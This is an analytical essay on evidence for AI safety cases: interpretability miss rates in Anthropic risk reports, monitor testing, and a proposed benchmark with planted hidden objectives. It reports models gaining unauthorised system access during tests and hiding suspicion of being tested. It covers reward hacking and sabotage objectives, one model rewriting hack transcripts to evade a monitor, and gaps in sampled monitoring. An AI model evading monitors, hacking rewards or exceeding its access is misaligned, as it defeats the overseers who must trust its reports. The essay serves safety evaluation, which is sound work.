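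The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic argues that its training is unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals, that its assessment of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of such goals, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from that assessment. Anthropic considers none of these claims sufficient by itself.

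Interpretability contributes something to each claim, most specifically to the claim about hiding. Researchers spent several person-weeks examining the internals of Opus 4.6, both by hand and with semi-automated agents. Anthropic thinks it "likely, though not certain" that they would have caught misaligned goals active in a broad variety of contexts. It does not think they would likely have caught misalignment that appears only in contexts they did not study.

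This is a judgment about a miss rate, but Anthropic does not give a number. "Likely" might mean missing one such goal in ten or four in ten. The closest thing to a measurement comes from exercises with deliberately misaligned models. In one, an automated behavioural audit identified 7 of 10 odd behaviours that researchers had induced through instructions. One of the three it missed, quietly underperforming on research, is relevant to sabotage. In another, the audit rated four subtly misaligned models as worse than their normal counterparts. People who briefly reviewed the results found highly concerning behaviour in all four misaligned models, but they also found some in all four normal models because of how researchers had trained the normal models.

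These exercises tested behavioural methods or whole audits, so they do not give a miss rate for the interpretability work on Opus 4.6. They also used weaker models, and Anthropic had not repeated all of the exercises with its newest tools and most capable models.

The February report also describes using interpretability to address the risk that a model behaves well only while it believes it is being tested. Researchers altered Opus 4.6's activations to suppress features that could lead it to believe it was in a test, and ran most of the important evaluations with and without this change. If the model behaves equally well both times, that supports the behavioural evidence, provided that the suppression worked. Researchers could test the suppression method on a model they had trained to misbehave only when it believes nobody is testing it.

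Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. When discussing its experience with earlier models, Anthropic writes that a limited amount of interpretability work gives it further reassurance. This supports a background expectation about how its models usually turn out, and Anthropic gives no error rate for it.

Anthropic was much more specific about a different method, automated monitoring of training. The monitor looks for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Researchers ran it on realistic examples of known hacks to see what it would miss. It flagged about 90% of the hacks often enough that Anthropic would rate them as severe issues if they appeared in training. Anthropic describes the ones it missed, such as stating a wrong answer so confidently that an automated grader accepts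 it.

The researchers then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitor had reliably caught. A single rewrite lowered detection rates by 1–60% but never brought a hack below the severity threshold. The model brought about 40% of the hacks below the threshold when it had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds. Three days after publication, Anthropic clarified that the test had covered only one key component of the monitoring system.

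A reader of this test's results knows which cases the researchers used, what counted as detection, which cases the monitor missed, and how the result changed when a model tried to evade the monitor. Researchers could report the same things about a probe or an SAE.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on it, Zvi Mowshowitz says Anthropic concedes that many of the other claims would fail if this one did. He points out that the evidence for the first claim comes from evaluations, which a covertly capable model might recognise, but he thinks the evidence from natural language autoencoders (NLAs) is somewhat reassuring.

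A natural language autoencoder (NLA) converts a model's activation into readable text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that, during safety testing, NLAs suggested that Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview believed they were being tested more often than they said. NLAs therefore help researchers decide how far to trust behavioural tests. The reassurance they give depends on how often they miss a suspicion that the model has. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the August report that unstated awareness of being tested may be more common than it believes.

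The August report's definition, as quoted by Mowshowitz, counts a computation as misaligned if it could affect the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it. To understand it that well, the person might need "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". In WSD terms, the definition relies on an ideal annotator who is not yet available. Benchmark designers can apply it only in planted cases, where they have some independent knowledge of what the model is computing.

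In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The earlier pilot report on Opus 4 left out interpretability and the February report on Opus 4.6 included it, yet both rated the risk of sabotage as very low but not negligible. Interpretability may still have made a difference, because Opus 4.6 was more capable than Opus 4 and might have received a worse rating without it.

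Other developers have relied on evidence from behaviour and written reasoning. In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers outlined a safety case in which a model's failure on tests of stealth and situational awareness is evidence that it could not cause severe harm by scheming. OpenAI has studied how much its models' written reasoning reveals. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Both approaches become less useful as models improve, because a model may start to pass the stealth tests or do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

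### Which method is better, and how often it misses

A leaderboard such as MIB's is designed to rank methods, which helps a researcher decide what to try first. The reader of a safety case usually has a result from one method and needs to know how often that method misses the relevant problem on this model under these conditions.

The difference is easiest to see with numbers. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that a model has a dangerous hidden goal. Let *m* be the method's miss rate and *f* the rate at which it raises a false alarm on harmless models. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the model has the goal becomes

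*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

The table assumes that *p* is 5% and *f* is 10%.

| Miss rate | Probability of a hidden goal after a clean search |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 5.0% |

A method that flags 10% of models with hidden goals and 10% of harmless models is useless here. A method that flags 20% of models with hidden goals, and still 10% of harmless ones, would rank higher on a leaderboard, and with enough test cases the difference would be statistically significant. Yet a clean result from the better method lowers the probability of a hidden goal only from 5% to 4.5%. In other cases, the second-best method may be good enough for the safety case and much cheaper to run.

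WSD competitions also ranked systems, but the builder of a search engine could not tell from a ranking whether the winner was accurate enough to use. Sanderson's simulation with pseudowords came closer to answering that question by estimating how accurate disambiguation had to be before it stopped harming retrieval. A safety case needs a similar threshold, which its writers have to derive from the harm they want to prevent.

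A single miss rate can hide failures on the cases that matter most, just as average WSD scores hid failures on rare senses. A method could find nearly every goal that is active almost everywhere and still miss most of those that appear only in rare situations. Anthropic's February judgment separates these two kinds of goal, so it is more informative on this point than an overall score.

The miss rate also has to cover the whole search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude models might have had internet access by mistake. Anthropic found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, but its search for relevant transcripts had overlooked a set that contained a fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents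 and no others as serious. A miss rate measured on the transcripts in the first scan would not have included the fourth incident, however accurately the scan had classified them.

If a search covers a share *c* of the relevant cases and recognises a share *r* of the problems in them, it finds *c* × *r* of all the problems. According to Mowshowitz, one of Anthropic's internal monitors reads a 25% sample of potentially impactful actions in the most common coding tools. If it recognised 90% of the harmful actions it read, it would catch 22.5% of the harmful actions there. Other monitors cover some of the same activity, and Anthropic argues that a model would need many attempts to cause a catastrophe. If ten attempts each had an independent 22.5% chance of being caught, the monitor would catch at least one about 92% of the time.

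The assumption of independence may be wrong. Mowshowitz worries that the filter Anthropic uses to discard false alarms might also discard real problems in predictable patterns. If it always discarded one kind of action, a model could repeat that action ten times without becoming more likely to be caught. Absorption in SAEs could cause the same problem, because a general feature with a gap would miss every example in that gap.

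Safety cases that combine several methods also assume that the methods' errors are independent. Two methods that each miss 20% of hidden goals will together miss 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same goals. In April, Anthropic described its sources of evidence as "often independent". A benchmark could check for independence by running the methods on the same planted cases and publishing the results for each case, much as Pedersen compared which items different Senseval-2 systems got right.

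### How much weight the evidence deserves

Interpretability deserves some weight now partly because it can reveal things that behaviour does not. If a model internally represents that it is probably being tested but its output does not mention this, researchers who read only the output will miss it. The need for such evidence may also be growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards present-day safety work partly for this reason. Anthropic also plans to make meaningful use of interpretability in alignment assessments of models that could automate AI research. Researchers who wait for perfect interpretability methods would have to rely entirely on models' outputs, which are becoming weaker evidence.

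Anthropic's defenders can also argue that it has not relied heavily on interpretability. In February it treated interpretability as one source of evidence among many, said where the methods would probably fail, and admitted that it did not understand its models' internal states well enough for a definitive assessment. Evidence can be useful without a measured error rate, as expert judgment often is in other fields.

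The objection is that nobody outside the company can tell how much "some weight" should be. The researchers who carried out the investigation work for the developer, and readers have only those researchers' impression of how well it would have worked on a hidden goal. The published tests give reasons for caution. In AuditBench, for example, tools that read a model's internals did not help on average with the models trained more strongly against confessing. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to the August report's reliance on monitoring. Anthropic argues that it would notice if its models behaved badly, but it did not notice the internet access in its own tests until events at OpenAI prompted a review.

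Much of this disagreement goes away if we separate findings of a problem from clean results. When NLAs suggested that models suspected they were being tested, that finding was a defeater for the behavioural evidence. Researchers can investigate such a finding by other means, and it matters even if the method misses many similar cases. They do need to know how often the method raises false alarms. A clean result gives them nothing to investigate, so its value depends almost entirely on how often the method misses real problems. On present evidence, a reviewer should take positive findings seriously and give clean results little weight unless the developer has tested the method on comparable models with known problems.

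A miss rate should be published with the conditions of the test, because planted cases can be easier to detect than natural ones. Some safety researchers might object that this difference makes the rate falsely precise, but that is a weaker reason to leave the rate out. Anthropic's test of its training monitor was also limited to known hacks, and the company had to correct its description of what the test covered. Readers could still see and judge those limits, which they cannot do with the word "likely".

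## A worked benchmark design

The benchmark proposed here, which nobody has built, would test methods meant to detect whether a model has a specified hidden objective. It would measure their miss rate, which a safety case needs.

Existing guidance covers part of the work. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they choose a test. It does not cover building new tests, or measuring a model's tendencies as opposed to its abilities. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language model benchmarks and provides a checklist for designers. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

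### The claim

The organisers start by writing down the claim that a good score should support. For example, they might claim that the method will report a given objective from the benchmark's list at least 90% of the time when a model has it, and at most 10% of the time when the model does not. Whoever writes the safety case would set these two figures, much as Sanderson estimated a threshold for search.

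For this benchmark, a model has an objective if it acts to advance that objective when its users or developers have asked for something else. The objective is hidden if the model denies having it when asked. Researchers can check both conditions from the model's behaviour, without trusting any interpretability method. The definition leaves out aims that have not yet affected that behaviour, which is a real gap.

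Entrants fix their method's settings and their rule for counting a result as a "yes" before they see the test models. This follows the argument in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) that an interpretability claim can serve as an evaluation only if a test could prove it wrong. The organisers also publish a list of the conclusions each possible result would allow and forbid, an idea from *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, 2026). One forbidden conclusion is that a model has no hidden objectives, because the method only tests for objectives that somebody has named.

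### The list of objectives

The list has 200 objectives in about 20 groups. A group called "weakening oversight" might include sabotaging safety research, disabling monitoring and hiding abilities during tests. Each entry is an aim described in ordinary language rather than an SAE feature, because two SAEs trained on the same data can share fewer than half of their features.

Before the first edition, reviewers test the list on practice models and editors rewrite the entries that cause confusion. The organisers then freeze the list for that edition, as Rumshisky and Batiukova did with their verb senses. Anyone can report a fault, as SemCor's annotators eventually could. A panel decides what to change for the next edition and publishes its reasons. Nobody who has entered a method may sit on the panel, because changes to the list could affect their scores. In the lexEN study, the choice of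 sense groups alone moved the leading models' scores by several points.

### Models and labels

From the list, the organisers draw 60 objectives at random and plant each one in four models.

| Part of the benchmark | Models | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 30 objectives that affect most conversations | 120 | Misses |
| 30 objectives that affect only rare situations | 120 | Misses on rare cases |
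| Harmless models | 60 | False alarms |
| Natural cases | As many as developers will release | Reported one by one |

Rare cases have their own row because WSD systems could score well overall while failing on rare senses.

The benchmark's developers teach each objective to two of its four models with example conversations and to the other two with invented documents. In each pair, one model's training data also includes a lot of ordinary text, because narrow finetuning leaves traces that are easy to read. They also train all of these models not to confess. This variety matters because a tool's success can depend on the type of model. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found an average success rate across tools of 51.3% on the easiest type and 22.2% on the hardest.

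The harmless models go through the same kinds of training with innocent content. Otherwise a method could score well by detecting that someone had finetuned the model.

Three reviewers then label every model independently, without seeing the output of any method under test. They read transcripts from scenarios written to bring out the planted behaviour, like the 50 per model that Sheshadri and colleagues used to check that their training had worked. For natural cases, they also see any training records the developer can provide. Each reviewer chooses an objective, "no hidden objective" or "cannot answer", and a label stands if two reviewers choose it. A similar rule exposed the unusable items in lexEN. If the reviewers cannot confirm a planted objective, the organisers replace the model before testing starts.

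Harmless models need this check as well. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that Llama already had, so an apparent false alarm could be a real quirk. When a method reports an objective in a harmless model, reviewers re-examine that model, mixed in with models that no method has flagged. Reviewing only the flagged models would be one-sided, as lexEN's review was.

### Questions and scores

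The organisers ask three questions about each planted model: whether it has the planted objective, whether it has a related objective from the same group, and whether it has an objective from a different group. For a model that sabotages safety research, the second question might be whether it disables monitoring. For a harmless model, the organisers ask about three objectives it does not have.

On the fine score, a method must output "yes" for the planted objective and "no" for the other two. On the coarse score, a "yes" for either objective in the right group counts as a detection. The coarse score may be enough for a developer who will investigate any warning, but an argument about one particular objective needs the fine score. The organisers publish both scores, each with its own baselines, because merging senses in the word sense disambiguation competitions raised the baseline's score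 as well as the competing systems' scores.

A method may also answer "cannot tell". Because some WSD systems gained precision by skipping items, the organisers calculate the miss rate twice, first excluding these answers and then counting them as misses. If a method detects 24 of the 30 rare objectives and answers "cannot tell" for the other six, its miss rates are 0% and 20%. A safety case can cite the 0% figure only if the method gave a definite answer about the developer's own model. Similarly, Zhu and Chang reported that 17 of the 72 units to test in their simulation lacked enough reference data, rather than scoring them anyway.

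### Baselines

Four baselines answer the same questions as the method:

- **A constant answer.** Always saying "no" would be right on 660 of the 900 questions, or 73%, so the organisers do not publish overall accuracy. Always saying "yes" would produce no misses at all, so they never publish a miss rate without the false alarm rate.
- **Prompting alone.** An AI agent questions the model with the same computing budget as the method, because prompting tools did best in AuditBench.
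- **An ordinary probe.** The organisers train it on separate models with known objectives, because SAE probes brought no average gain over ordinary ones in the tests by Kantamneni and colleagues.
- **A random dictionary.** They replace the method's learned directions with random ones, since SAEs with random dictionaries have sometimes matched trained SAEs on probing.

They also report whether the method found any objective that all the baselines missed, because such a method could be worth running even with a middling score.

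The false alarm rate limits how many objectives a developer can check. At 5% per objective, a harmless model would trigger about ten false alarms over the full list of 200. A method that is good enough to test for one named objective could therefore produce too many false alarms to be useful for screening a model against the whole list.

### Private models and frozen versions

The list of objectives is public, but the 60 chosen from it and the models themselves are private. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a recent precedent for private data, a programme in which NIST, the US standards agency, grades models on data that only it provides. Secrecy is harder with interpretability methods because they need the model's activations, so entrants submit code and the organisers run it on their own machines.

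Every year the organisers retire a third of the objectives, publish those models with their labels, and plant new objectives. Outsiders can then check the labels, as they did for WSD, but they have to wait one to three years.

As with lexEN and SAEBench, any correction creates a new version and the old one stays available. The organisers also store every answer.

### What a score with no misses shows

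Suppose a method misses a share *m* of hidden objectives in general. The chance that it misses none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *m* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*CORE-RL* (2026) identifies this as the zero-failure case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard interval for proportions. Using the same formula, *R-BED* (2026) calculates that the bound falls below 10% after 29 trials without a failure, below 1% after 299 and below 0.1% after 2,995.

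The result depends heavily on what counts as an independent case. AuditBench, for example, has four models for each behaviour. If a tool had succeeded in all 16 runs on every model, someone could calculate three very different bounds.

| What counts as one case | Number of cases | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each run | 896 | 0.3% |
| Each model | 56 | 5.2% |
| Each behaviour | 14 | 19.3% |

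The 0.3% is clearly wrong, because repeated runs on one model provide little evidence about other models. The 5.2% would be right if detecting flattery in one model made the tool no more likely to detect it in the other three. That is hard to believe, since the four models share the behaviour and often its signs. If the results for each behaviour always rose and fell together, the right figure would be 19.3%.

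The right figure is probably in between. A common approximation divides the number of models by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, where *k* is the number of models per behaviour and ρ is the correlation between their results. With *k* = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the 56 models count as about 22 independent cases, and the bound is about 12.5%. But a test without any misses gives no data for estimating ρ, so the cautious choice is to count behaviours. Zhu and Chang made the same choice when they found no false detections in 20 components or in the 54 finer units within them. Their official result was the 13.9% bound from the components, not the 5.4% bound from the units.

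In the proposed benchmark, the organisers pick one of the four models for each objective at random, and only these 60 models count towards the upper bound on the miss rate. The other 180 show how results vary with the way the objective was planted. With no misses among the 60, the bound is 4.9%. With no misses among the 30 rare objectives, the bound for that group is 9.5%, just low enough to support the 90% detection rate in the original claim.

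Requiring a perfect score would be harsh, however. A method with a true miss rate of 2% would have no misses in 30 cases only about 55% of the time, and a single miss would raise the bound to 14.9%. To allow one miss and still keep the bound below 10%, the organisers would need 46 rare objectives, and the same method would then pass about 77% of the time. Bean and colleagues ask designers to justify their sample size, and on this test 30 is a minimum that a better-funded benchmark should exceed.

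The random draw from the list also matters. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes a system's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which is less certain. A method with no misses has a miss rate of zero on the 60 chosen objectives. The 4.9% upper bound applies to the full list of 200, and it holds because the organisers chose at random which 60 to plant. AuditBench's designers chose their 14 behaviours themselves, so even the 19.3% bound depends on those behaviours being typical.

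### From planted to natural cases

The two AuditBench bounds and the 4.9% do not apply to objectives that arise naturally in training, because the formula assumes that the test cases come from the same population as the cases of interest. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, distinguishes the size of a sample from whether it represents real conditions and whether success on it generalises. Adding more planted models increases the sample size but does not address the other two problems.

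A simple calculation shows how much is at stake. Suppose that a share *w* of natural cases resemble the planted ones closely enough for the method to miss only a share *m* of them, and that it might miss all the others. Its miss rate on natural cases could then be as high as

*wm* + (1 − *w*)

With *m* at 5% and *w* at 60%, the result is 43%. Nobody knows *w*, and it could be low if narrow finetuning makes planted models unusually easy to read. Lee and colleagues mention a case where the population changed but the model stayed the same. Researchers had identified a "refusal" feature in chat conversations, and it failed to generalise to web text.

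A developer who wants to use the bound for natural cases therefore has to argue that planted cases are at least as hard to detect as natural ones. The four kinds of planting could provide some evidence for this if misses stay rare as the planting becomes more realistic. If misses increase instead, the developer should expect even more of them on natural cases.

Natural cases would be better evidence, but there are few of them. If the organisers obtained five and the method detected all five, the bound would still be 45%, and that assumes the five are a random sample. They would not be, because people can only supply cases already found. The organisers therefore list each natural case separately, describe how it was found, and never average the natural cases with the planted ones.

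An objective might also be missing from the list. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a way to bound the chance of meeting a type of failure that has not yet appeared in testing. The method draws test inputs at random from a specified distribution until the bound is low enough. It could help with failures in a model's answers, where a developer can sample realistic requests. It is harder to apply to hidden objectives, because there is no population of naturally misaligned models to sample from.

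### Comparing two methods

Before ranking methods, the organisers measure each method's noise by running it five times with different random seeds, retraining any dictionary it uses each time. If the detection rate has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, Chanin's rule gives a minimum reliable difference between two methods of 3.93 × 2, or 7.9 points. If the organisers compare averages of five runs, this minimum falls to about 3.5 points.

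The choice of objectives adds another kind of noise. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends comparing systems on the same items, which cancels the noise they share, and reporting a confidence interval for the difference. Suppose method A detects 54 of the 60 objectives and method B detects 48. Their results differ on ten objectives, eight detected only by A and two only by B. A's lead of 10 percentage points is larger than the 7.9 needed for single runs, but two equally good methods would split ten differing results at least this unevenly about 11% of the time. The organisers would therefore report the lead but rank the two methods as tied.

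### Costs and objections

The benchmark would be expensive. Sheshadri and colleagues generated 40,000 documents per behaviour for the models that learned from documents, and at that rate 60 objectives would need 2.4 million. The 900 reviews, three for each of 300 models, would take one person about a year at two hours each. Testing one method and the three baselines that need computation, with five runs each, would produce 18,000 answers. If an agent used 25,000 tokens per answer, the length of an AuditBench investigation, the total would be 450 million. AuditBench's main experiment needed 11,648 such investigations, so a well-funded group could afford the computing, but finding enough qualified reviewers may be harder.

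A smaller group could save money by planting each objective in one model instead of four, with the type of planting chosen at random. The bound would stay the same, but the group would learn much less about whether the method depends on how the objective was planted. Cutting the number of objectives would be worse, because the bound rises to 13.9% with 20 objectives.

The yearly schedule could also leave a known error in place for months, which is a serious drawback in a fast-moving field. The organisers can publish a warning at once and rescore the stored answers when the correction comes out. More frequent editions would fix errors sooner but make it harder to tell whether a method had improved or the test had changed.

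The shortage of natural cases is a more fundamental objection, and money could not fully remove it. Critics could reasonably say that the benchmark measures how well methods find things researchers have hidden, and that a precise score for this will mislead people about the problem they care about. The best reply is that a poor score can still rule a method out, unless its defenders can show that natural cases are easier. A good score is much weaker evidence, so the organisers' list of forbidden conclusions has to appear beside it.

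Finally, developers may release several models in the time it takes to produce one edition. A miss rate measured on last year's model might not apply to a new one that represents its aims differently. For each new model, the developer could plant ten of the objectives again and let the organisers run the method. Ten cases are too few for a useful bound, since the upper bound on the miss rate would be 26% even if the method missed none, but they can reveal a sharp decline in performance. A method with a true miss rate of 5% would miss four or more of the ten only about once in a thousand tries. If the method missed that many, the developer should stop citing the old figure until the organisers have run the full test on the new model.
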